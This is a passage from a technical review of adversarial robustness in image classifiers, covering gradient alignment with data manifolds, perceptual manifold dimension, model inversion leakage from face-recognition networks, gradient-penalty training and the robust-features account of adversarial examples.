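Accuracy on the data barely constrains a classifier's off-manifold gradient. A 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues, restated in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), shows that for almost any chosen off-manifold gradient, there is a function that equals zero everywhere on the manifold and has that gradient there. Adding this function to a classifier changes its gradient but none of its outputs on the data. *How to track your tangent space* adds that in practice, the network's capacity, the optimiser and any regularisers restrict the off-manifold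 gradients a trained network can have.

### Why gradient alignment and off-manifold robustness are equivalent

Srinivas and colleagues define off-manifold robustness by adding Gaussian noise u to an input and comparing the output's response to the off-manifold part of the noise with its response to the whole. Their proof that this matches gradient alignment is short:

1. For very small noise, the output changes by ∇f · u.
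2. If each coordinate of u has variance σ², the average of (∇f · u)² is σ²‖∇f‖².
3. For the off-manifold part of the noise alone, the average is σ²‖(I − P)∇f‖².
4. Dividing the third step by the second cancels σ² and leaves the off-manifold share of the squared gradient.

The theorem holds for any differentiable function, so it doesn't establish whether training produces alignment, but it does let us measure one property in place of the other. For the adversarially trained MNIST32 network, the ratio is about 0.54, so it still responds slightly more to the off-manifold part of small Gaussian noise than to the on-manifold part.

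### Signal and distractor

A perfect classifier would not respond to every change along the data manifold. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the backgrounds are unrelated to the label, a change of background gives another realistic photograph but no reason to change the answer. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. They argue that the gradients of the Bayes classifier lie on the "signal manifold", because

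∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − ∇log p(x)

The first term on the right gives the direction that makes the image more typical of class y, and the second gives the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. The distractor contributes equally to both terms, so it cancels. This requires the densities to be defined off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues assume a slightly noisy version of the data.

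This refines their heuristic that the robustness penalty spares on-manifold sensitivity because the network needs it to fit the labels. Fitting the labels requires sensitivity only to the signal, so the penalty should also suppress responses to the background, even where a change of background stays on the data manifold.

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and added noise either to the digit or to the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this gap was relatively much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence for the refinement because the letter is a distractor by construction. The refinement is harder to apply to photographs, because in a dataset with many classes the background often helps to predict the label, and then the image may have no distractor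 to separate out.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with randomised smoothing and with ℓ2 adversarial training, varying the strength of each and using ten random seeds. They took the tangent spaces from an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions. At each test image, they added random on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length and measured how much the output changed.

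They also compared the gradients with the score of a diffusion model. The score is the direction in pixel space that most increases the density of the data, and a diffusion model estimates it by learning to remove noise from images. The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how an older image classifier responds to two pictures, and it matches human judgements well. All three training methods went through the same three regimes:

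| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Similarity to the diffusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but higher than on-manifold | About constant | Low and rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | About constant | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falling | Falling | Declining |

Accuracy dropped sharply only in the excessive regime. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, similarity to the score also rose with the strength of adversarial training, then declined along with accuracy when training became excessive. Pretrained robust networks on full ImageNet also showed the rise. Srinivas and colleagues do not report the on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivities for these larger datasets, so the evidence that the regimes have the same geometric cause comes from CIFAR-10.

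The long stretch in which only off-manifold sensitivity falls is the best evidence that robust training acts selectively. It appeared with three methods, all of which treat on- and off-manifold directions alike. But the point where the two sensitivities cross is a weak standard for alignment. Perturbations of equal length measure sensitivity along a typical single direction, and CIFAR-10 has an estimated 2,944 off-manifold directions and only 128 on-manifold ones. When the two responses are equal and the noise is small, the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space is √(128/3,072), or about 0.20, the same as chance.

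The difference matters more for attacks, which follow the gradient, than for random noise. At the crossing point, the worst small off-manifold perturbation would change the output about 4.8 times as much as the worst on-manifold perturbation of the same length. The off-manifold sensitivity measured in this test therefore has to fall well below the on-manifold sensitivity before attacks along the manifold become as effective as attacks off it.

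The results for ordinary networks also conflict. The networks Srinivas and colleagues tested responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, which implies alignment below chance. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations also had alignment slightly below chance. Bordt and colleagues found gradients aligned above chance on every dataset, with a fraction of 0.27 for the CIFAR-10 images in their user study. Bordt and colleagues trained and tested on autoencoder reconstructions, which lie on the estimated manifold, while Srinivas and colleagues used the original photographs. An autoencoder loses fine detail, so some directions off its estimated manifold probably contain real image structure, which an ordinary classifier trained on the originals may use.

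The evidence also doesn't fully support the term "Bayes-aligned". The Bayes classifier for photographs is unknown, so Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion score as a substitute, which they list as a limitation. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison used a diffusion model without class information, whose score estimates ∇log p(x). The Bayes classifier's gradient is the class-conditional score minus this term. They found no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison with a class-conditional model, but the conditional score also includes ∇log p(x). Bordt and colleagues had pointed out that this term can be large when data concentrate tightly around a manifold, because away from the manifold it points back towards the manifold. A close match to the score therefore shows that a gradient resembles the structure of images in general, but is weaker evidence that it separates the classes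 as the Bayes classifier would.

All of these measurements describe gradients at or very near real images. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the full set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They compared the main directions of variation in this set with those of natural images. For standard networks the overlap was consistent with chance, and for the most robust networks it was only slightly higher. A network can thus have well-aligned gradients at its training images even though the sets of inputs it confidently assigns to each class extend mostly in other directions.

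### Alignment and privacy leakage

Privacy research has made further measurements on larger networks. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct a recognisable picture of a person in its training data. The attacker usually searches the outputs of a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Let J be the matrix of the generator's derivatives and ∇L the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the picture. The attacker adjusts the numbers using only Jᵀ∇L. The columns of J span the tangent space of the generator's own manifold, so the off-manifold part of ∇L has no effect.

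Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, therefore predicted that networks are more vulnerable to inversion attacks when their gradients align with this manifold. The results were mixed. When they trained networks for greater alignment, the attack's success rate rose from 77.9% at an alignment score of 0.175 to 80.8% at 0.339, then fell to 69.7% at 0.406. The score is the same fraction that Bordt and colleagues used, computed on the gradients of the network's outputs, with tangent spaces estimated by a separate autoencoder. Clean accuracy fell steadily as alignment increased, which may explain the later drop in the attack's success.

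Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured how closely the gradient of the attacker's loss during the attack aligns with the generator's tangent space. They tested networks trained with and without various defences, on two face datasets and two architectures. Alignment was 0.14 to 0.22 for undefended networks and 0.39 to 0.51 for adversarially trained ones. These results confirm the effect of adversarial training on much larger images and extend it to ℓ∞ budgets, for which even the linear theory does not guarantee that gradients follow the manifold.

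Alignment was nevertheless a poor predictor of leakage. Smith and colleagues fitted one regression on the alignment score and another on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three small budgets. They fitted both to 16 networks and tested them on 32 others, using pseudo-R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect:

| Predictor of leakage | Pseudo-R² on fitted networks | Pseudo-R² on held-out networks |
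|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.244 | 0.085 |
| Clean and robust accuracy | 0.818 | 0.598 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment. The second regression has more predictors, and the alignment score depends on the generator and on the path that one particular attack happens to take. Smith and colleagues mention this dependence themselves. The choice of judge matters too. To decide whether a reconstruction had succeeded, they used a separate face classifier, in both a standard and an adversarially trained version. These are some of the results for ResNet-152 networks on the FaceScrub dataset:

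| Network | Alignment score | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Leakage, standard judge | Leakage, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.01 | 0.420 | 92.0% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.031 | 0.393 | 87.7% | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Trained with negative label smoothing | 0.216 | 78.4% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Undefended | 0.144 | 85.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Trained to be as fragile as possible | 0.021 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

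Across all 13 FaceScrub networks of this architecture, the rank correlation between leakage and alignment rises from about 0.34 with the standard judge to 0.69 with the robust one. The alignment regression used only the standard judge, so its low score probably understates the connection.

The main exception is negative label smoothing, a defence that disrupts the attacker's search by making the network overconfident. The network's gradients visibly traced faces, yet the standard attack mostly failed. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate, leakage under the standard judge rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The first attack had failed to exploit usable information about the faces in the gradients.

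## Do robust networks accept only inputs that resemble the data?

No, even the most robust networks confidently classify many images that look like noise to people. But a random image has to be changed much more to be accepted by these networks than by ordinary ones.

Adversarial training doesn't prevent a network from confidently classifying inputs that don't resemble the data, because almost all of the input space is more than ε away from any training example. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) notes that robustness research had concentrated on inputs near the data. A classifier that rightly has low confidence on an unfamiliar image can become very confident after a tiny change to the image.

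### Sampling the perceptual manifold

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues searched the rest of the input space. They call the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its "perceptual manifold" for that class. To sample this set for cats, for example, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random image, with each colour value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the probability that the network assigns to "cat".
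3. If the probability is below 0.9, change the image slightly in the direction that raises its logarithm fastest, and clip the colour values to between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability reaches 0.9, then keep the image.

Strictly speaking, this set has all 3,072 dimensions for every CIFAR-10 network, because the probability changes continuously and slightly altered copies of any image above the threshold are therefore above it too. Salvatore and colleagues instead estimate an effective dimension in two ways.

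The participation ratio uses the variances λᵢ of the samples along their principal directions:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the variance is spread evenly over m directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is m. If a few directions dominate, the ratio is close to the number of those directions.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a d-dimensional set, the share of samples whose ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d), so the median ratio is 2 in one dimension and 1.035 in twenty. The networks' estimated dimensions were still rising at a million images, so the estimates are lower bounds, but the networks ranked in the same order at every sample size.

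### Dimension and robust accuracy

Salvatore and colleagues applied both methods to 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, although they were not trained to reduce that dimension.

| Source of the images | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images of one class | – | About 10 |
| Standard network | 0% | About 3,060 |
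| Robust network | 43.21% | 1,397 (dogs) to 3,016 (frogs) |
| Robust network | 60.04% | 289 (horses) and 307 (dogs), among its lowest |
| Robust network | 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dogs) and 140 (horses), among its lowest |
| Most robust networks, average over classes | Over 70% | About 250 |

By the two-nearest-neighbour method, the most robust networks had about 150 dimensions and real images about 24.

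*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a participation ratio of 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which conflicts with the figure of 10 for real images. A ratio of 260 would put the most robust networks level with real images. But the paper also reports that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class, so the participation ratio can be at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The 260 must therefore come from a different calculation or an error.

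Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise. The exceptions came from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks, such as the horses, dogs and deer in the table. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples.

The overlap between the samples' main directions of variation and those of real images stays near chance however many directions one compares. Salvatore and colleagues took the directions that account for 90% of the variance in real images and compared them with more and more of the samples' directions. The overlap grew about as slowly as it would with random directions.

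The pattern was similar on ImageNet. Real images of one class had a participation ratio of about 20, while the inputs accepted by a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000, out of a maximum of 150,528. The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, and samples from the lowest-dimensional sets showed textures and parts of objects. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave a ratio of over 135,000 both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

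### Distance from a random image

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples: a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the perceptual manifold is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube of side 1. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

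(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

The first term is the part of the distance at right angles to the ellipsoid. R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths, and the second term is what remains if the ellipsoid isn't wide enough to reach below the point. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the formula gives these squared distances:

| Dimension d | Narrow ellipsoid (R = 1) | Ellipsoid wide enough to remove the second term |
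|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 510 |
| 250 | 500 | 470 |
| 3,072 | 468 | 0 |

At full dimension, the distance falls to zero only if R is at least √512 (about 22.6), the typical distance between two random images. A narrow ellipsoid of full dimension is almost as far away as a ten-dimensional one. In this model, closeness depends on the set being wide in most directions, and the number of dimensions is a poor guide to width.

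The measured squared distances ranged from almost zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Some exceed the model's maximum of 512 because the search does not look for the nearest confident image, so the measured distances are only upper bounds. Starting the search from real images of other classes gave slightly smaller distances that closely tracked those from noise.

These distances are much larger than the perturbations in an attack. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24.5, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. An attack succeeds as soon as the network ranks a wrong class first, even if that class's probability is far below 0.9. So small perturbations can still often fool a network for which the distance to the perceptual manifold is large.

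### What the starting noise contributes

The dimension estimates depend heavily on where the search starts. It starts from uniform noise, which has the same variance, 1/12, in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the search stops and the sample keeps nearly all of that noise. A million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. The standard networks have almost exactly these values, and the variances of their samples cluster around 0.1, close to 1/12.

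The correlation between dimension and distance is partly built into the method, because both depend on how far the search moves from the noise. The distances are more direct evidence. Very close to almost any random image, there is an image that a standard network confidently assigns to any chosen class, but this is usually not true for a robust network.

A low participation ratio doesn't show that a network rejects noise. The starting noise has a total variance of 256. If the search added another 256, all of it in ten directions, and left the noise untouched, the ratio would drop from 3,072 to about 40, even though the samples would vary as much as before in every other direction. The robust networks' samples did have less variance than noise in some directions, so added variance doesn't fully explain their low ratio. But they lacked the long tail of almost-zero variances found in real images.

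### Recognisable images from robust classifiers

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had used nearly the same procedure to generate realistic pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget, then changed a starting image to lower the loss for a chosen class. For ImageNet, they took 60 steps and kept the result within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the starting image. The pictures had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score rewards images that another classifier labels confidently. The classifier did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement between the two scores by noting that their pictures are essentially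 adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other networks.

The two results are compatible because a perceptual manifold can contain both realistic pictures and noise, and the search determines which of them it finds. Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting image from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real images of the target class. The participation ratio depends only on the covariance, so for CIFAR-10 these starting images would have a ratio of about 10. On ImageNet, the distance limit of 40 also keeps much of the starting image's layout and colour in the final picture. Santurkar and colleagues ran their search for a fixed number of steps, while Salvatore and colleagues stopped theirs at a set confidence. The training norm may matter too. When Santurkar and colleagues tried an ℓ∞-trained network on horses and zebras, it appeared to associate horses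 with blue sky, and the pictures were not plausible.

Starting the search from noise can work. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) changed Gaussian noise until its activations in a robust network's last hidden layer matched those of a given photograph. The resulting image resembled the photograph, even for classes that were absent from training. Matching a whole vector of activations constrains the image far more than a single class probability does.

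A different search method can also produce natural-looking images from a network without adversarial training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) built each image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 and adjusted all the layers together. Salvatore and colleagues had obtained samples that looked like noise from CLIP models, but this method used CLIP models to produce images with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs. The search avoids the noise-like images, which remain in CLIP's perceptual manifold.

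Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, altered noise until a network's activations matched those for a natural image, then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. Images from adversarially trained networks were more recognisable than those from standard networks, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. Yet across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not significantly predict recognisability (ρ = 0.31, P = 0.099). Two other networks, whose architectures had been changed to increase robustness, were about equally robust, but one produced much more recognisable images. Adversarial training makes the inputs a network classifies confidently look more natural, but apparently through some effect other than robustness itself.

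### Confidence, and whether dimension causes fragility

The 0.9 threshold is harder to reach for robust networks than for standard ones. Salvatore and colleagues put the typical confidence of robust networks on correctly classified images at 60–70%, against 85% or more for standard networks. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, also found lower confidence in 71 robust networks from RobustBench than in standard networks of the same designs. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, the top class's raw score must exceed the others by about 2.8 for a confidence of 0.65 and by 4.4 for 0.9. The search therefore has to make a robust network more confident than it is about most real photographs, which moves the samples further from the noise and probably lowers their participation ratio.

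Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. Halving all of a network's raw scores leaves every predicted class the same, so its true robust accuracy is unchanged, but its perceptual manifold shrinks. Two of the network designs that Grabinski and colleagues compared had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training. Setting the threshold relative to each network's confidence on real images would make the comparison fairer, but it might not remove the correlation, since a single scaling factor can't explain why the recognisable samples came from the lowest-dimensional classes *within* a network.

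The search also failed for two network-class pairs, and Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients. Neither omission seems large enough to reverse the trend.

Their causal claim, that robustness requires a low-dimensional perceptual manifold, is harder to defend. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios in the thousands for every class, so a network can gain a good deal of robustness while the inputs it classifies confidently still spread across most directions of input space.

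The earlier study by Fort and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different estimate of dimension. They searched random slices of the input space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before it contained an input that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 50%. The fewer it needed, the higher the dimension of the class region. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results don't contradict each other, but the link between dimension and robustness depends on the kind of robustness and on how one measures dimension.

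The geometric account doesn't predict that the set of accepted inputs has low dimension. A network that ignores off-manifold changes will accept an input however far it has moved off the manifold. In the two-point example, the robust classifier w = (1, 0) gives the point (1, 1000) the same score as the data point (1, 0). To reject inputs that don't resemble the data, a network has to become less confident when an input is far off the manifold. Adversarial training doesn't train networks to do this, because it keeps the original label on every altered example. People also accept some off-manifold inputs, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, so the set of images they accept is much larger than the set of real photographs.

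## Does imposing the geometry directly make a network robust?

Imposing the geometry directly helps, but it isn't the only way to make a network robust. Training a CIFAR-10 network's gradients to point in image-like directions, without any adversarial examples, recovers about 91% of the ℓ2 robustness that adversarial training provides. On ImageNet, penalising the size of the gradients recovers about 92% of the ℓ∞ robustness, even though the penalty contains no information about the manifold.

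These results would mean little if the attacks had failed because of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as a network's gradients not being useful for finding adversarial examples. The risk is high here because these training methods alter the gradients that most attacks follow. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines a network's internal representations at several noisy resolutions. With adaptive attacks, tailored to the defence, they cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in fully differentiable networks. AutoAttack reduces the risk because one of its component attacks uses no gradients.

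### Training gradients to point at other classes

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a penalty on the direction of the gradients to ordinary training. For an image x, let f_y be the network's raw score for class y, and let g_y be a target direction that should make the image look more like that class. The loss is

L(x) + λ Σ_y [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g_y(x))]

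The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, whatever their lengths, so the penalty does not constrain the size of the gradient. In the two-point example, only the direction matters, because multiplying w = (1, 3) by ten does not move its boundary.

Ganz and colleagues obtained their best targets from a diffusion model. They subtracted the score without class information from the score for class y, which estimates the gradient of log p(y | x), the same quantity that Srinivas and colleagues used to describe the Bayes classifier. They also tried a much cruder target: choose one arbitrary training image r_y for each class, and use the direction r_y − x. These are the AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

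| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| One training image per class as target | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Diffusion targets | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial (ℓ2) | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, a network trained with the diffusion targets has only 64% of the robustness of one trained against such attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect that the cosine penalty suits ℓ2 attacks better because it is based on Euclidean length. They also ran a range of ready-made attacks outside AutoAttack, but did not design an adaptive attack for their training method. The gains look real, though such an attack might lower them somewhat.

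As the penalty strength λ increased, the network became more robust and altered images looked more like their target classes. Adding the penalty to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% under ℓ2 attacks. The direction of the gradients therefore affects robustness even when the network already trains on attacks.

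### How accurately the targets describe the manifold

In a simulation with a known manifold, imposing the geometry made a network more robust by moving its decision boundary away from the data. Ganz and colleagues placed six clusters of points from two alternating classes along a line in the plane. An ordinary network classified every clean test point correctly, but its boundary ran close to the line, as in the dimpled manifold model, and a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero. When the network was trained so that its gradients pointed toward the nearest examples of each class, the boundary was further from the data and accuracy under the same attack was 75.5%.

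The one-image targets recovered 77% of the ℓ2 robustness, which is harder to explain this way because they describe the manifold of photographs poorly. For example, moving in a straight line from a picture of a frog to a picture of a truck produces a double exposure, which isn't a realistic photograph.

The robustness may instead come from how little the targets change direction near an image. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a perturbation of length 0.5 rotates the direction r_y − x by at most about 1.5 degrees. If a network's gradients followed these targets throughout the neighbourhood of an image, they would hardly change direction there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that penalising curvature directly produces robustness without any reference to a manifold. Testing targets that vary just as slowly but look nothing like images would help to separate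 the two explanations, but Ganz and colleagues did not do this.

Ganz and colleagues' results for a vision transformer favour the geometric explanation. Its robust accuracy at the same ℓ2 budget was 61.02% with diffusion targets but only 15.47% with one-image targets. ℓ2 adversarial training, which works poorly for transformers trained from scratch on small datasets, reached 42.99%. However, they tuned λ separately for each kind of target, and the chosen value was 30 times larger for the diffusion targets, so better targets may have helped partly by allowing a stronger penalty.

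*DeepDefense* (2025) proposes aligning the loss gradient with the input image itself, a target that contains even less information about the manifold. If the gradient is parallel to the image, a very small perturbation at right angles to the image does not change the loss. This holds only to first order, so the loss may still curve upwards within the attack budget. The target also covers just one direction of variation, roughly a change in brightness, whereas a manifold of photographs has many.

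### Alignment with a known subspace

Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, removed the uncertainty about the manifold by choosing it themselves. They projected MNIST onto 28 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, so that all the data lay in a flat subspace. They then trained a network with two hidden layers to minimise

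L(x) + α · ‖∇L‖ / ‖P∇L‖

where P projects onto the subspace. The ratio is the inverse of the alignment measure used by Bordt and colleagues, and it equals 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace.

The resulting network was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, although its gradients were slightly better aligned. In their abstract, Geyer and colleagues conclude that alignment improves robustness to gradient-based attacks. In the body, however, they say the gain against PGD was too small to call the network robust, and they conclude that alignment does not imply robustness to non-linear attacks. *Persistent Classification* (2024), a later account of the experiment, also reports only a slight improvement.

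The experiment used the one-step method and PGD, without AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. A gain against a one-step attack that mostly disappears against a multi-step attack is a common sign of gradient masking. It could also mean that the gradient is aligned at the image but not a short distance away, where PGD takes its later steps. A third possibility is that the attacks that still succeed run along the subspace, where the penalty offers no protection. Any of these would explain why alignment at the data points was not enough, but the experiment doesn't test a network that ignores off-manifold changes throughout the attack budget.

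### A manifold penalty that acts mostly off the manifold

*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) starts from Belkin's manifold penalty, which relies on a graph of nearby examples, but CIFAR-10 has too few images for such a graph. Jin and Rinard calculate that the 50,000 training images could not cover a 16-dimensional space even if each image covered a ball of radius 0.25.

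They therefore created new neighbours by perturbing each image, and dropped the links between different images because those links had almost no weight. In the final version, the penalty compares the network's outputs at two opposite corners of the ℓ∞ box around an image:

‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖²

Each coordinate of ρ is +ε or −ε at random. If f is close to linear in the box, this penalty averages 4ε² times the sum of the squared gradient norms of the outputs, so it penalises gradient size in all directions. Despite its name, the method mostly penalises off-manifold sensitivity, because nearly all of these directions lead off the manifold.

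A second penalty discourages neurons from switching on or off between the two corners, which keeps a ReLU network closer to linear. With both penalties, a PreActResNet18 reached a clean accuracy of 69.95% and a robust accuracy of 40.54% under PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had reached a robust accuracy of 45.8% with a different network. The first penalty alone gave a robust accuracy of 20.11%, and the second alone gave 24.87%, so the penalties work much better together.

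Masking explains little of this result. The robust accuracy was 36.90% under an extended version of AutoAttack. For a smaller network, Jin and Rinard used exact verification, which can prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. The proof succeeded for 21.04% of test images, and the network classified 25.56% correctly under PGD. PGD therefore overstated this network's robustness by at most 4.52 percentage points.

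### Penalising gradient size on natural images

The gradient penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet contains no image-like target. It recovered 92% of the robustness of adversarial training in a Swin Transformer, but in ResNet-50 networks the share depended on the activation function:

| Activation function | Clean accuracy with the penalty | Robust accuracy with the penalty | Robust accuracy with adversarial training | Share recovered |
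|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 31.60% | 22% |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.34% | 30.00% | 32.64% | 92% |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.84% | 30.58% | 33.40% | 92% |

Replacing ReLUs with GeLUs raised robust accuracy by about 23 percentage points for networks trained with the penalty, but only about 1 point for adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at points away from the image, so it can detect a jump in the gradient that a penalty at the image misses. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 trained with the penalty reached 39.60% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 42.05% for the adversarially trained network.

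All these figures come from AutoAttack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked the ImageNet transformer for masking. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 points. Attacks computed on the transformer itself were more effective against it than attacks computed on the adversarially trained network, whereas masking often produces the opposite order. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. These results are the best evidence against masking for any penalty tested on large images.

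The penalty also changed the direction of the gradients, although it applied only to their size. In the ordinary transformer, gradient magnitude was lower near image edges, with a correlation of −0.45. In both the penalised and the adversarially trained transformer, the correlation was +0.56. Making gradients small can therefore also make them follow the image, in line with the heuristic of Srinivas and colleagues.

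To test the effect of the gradient's direction alone, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to match the gradient of a likely class's score to a map of the image's edges, with no penalty on the gradient's size. Robust accuracy reached 35.02%, about 62% of the figure for adversarial training. The gradient's correlation with edges was +0.61, higher than in the adversarially trained network, so closer alignment with edges does not necessarily make a network more robust.

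Another variant trained only the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel to match the image's edges. The gradients then resembled the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. People can recognise an object in the magnitudes even when following the gradient would add noise to the image, so a gradient that looks like the object is poor evidence that the gradient lies along the manifold.

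### Predictive but fragile features

The main rival to the geometric account concerns the information a network uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f from the input to a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ within the budget, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

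A useful feature that fails the second condition helps on clean images, but an attacker can exploit it to cause errors. On this account, ordinary networks are fragile because they use every predictive pattern available, and adversarial training makes them stop using the fragile ones.

The central experiment removes the usual connection between pictures and labels:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
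2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole dataset of such images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

If the perturbations only exploited accidents of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy on the original test set, where guessing gives 10%. The new labels in this version were random, so a perturbation might have added a faint trace of the target's visible features. In a second version, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer on the test set, but accuracy was still 33.4%.

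Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes of adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues measured one, "adversarial bugs", which are perturbations that fool one network without changing the features that similar networks use. For each successful attack, they checked whether it also changed the predictions of four networks with the same design but different random starts. At a perturbation size of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network had almost no effect on the other four. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. They also built relabelled datasets from attacks designed not to transfer, and networks trained on these scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

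Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the shared features rose from 0.013 to 0.051. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights move slightly, made bugs rarer but left that average at 0.013. It raised robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%, so removing bugs alone adds little robustness.

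### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features instead of removing them. They study a two-layer ReLU network and assume each input combines a few of d possible hidden patterns. Ordinary training gives each neuron a large component along one of these patterns, plus a small "dense mixture" of nearly all of them. The mixture accumulates because every gradient step also follows the average correlation between inputs and labels.

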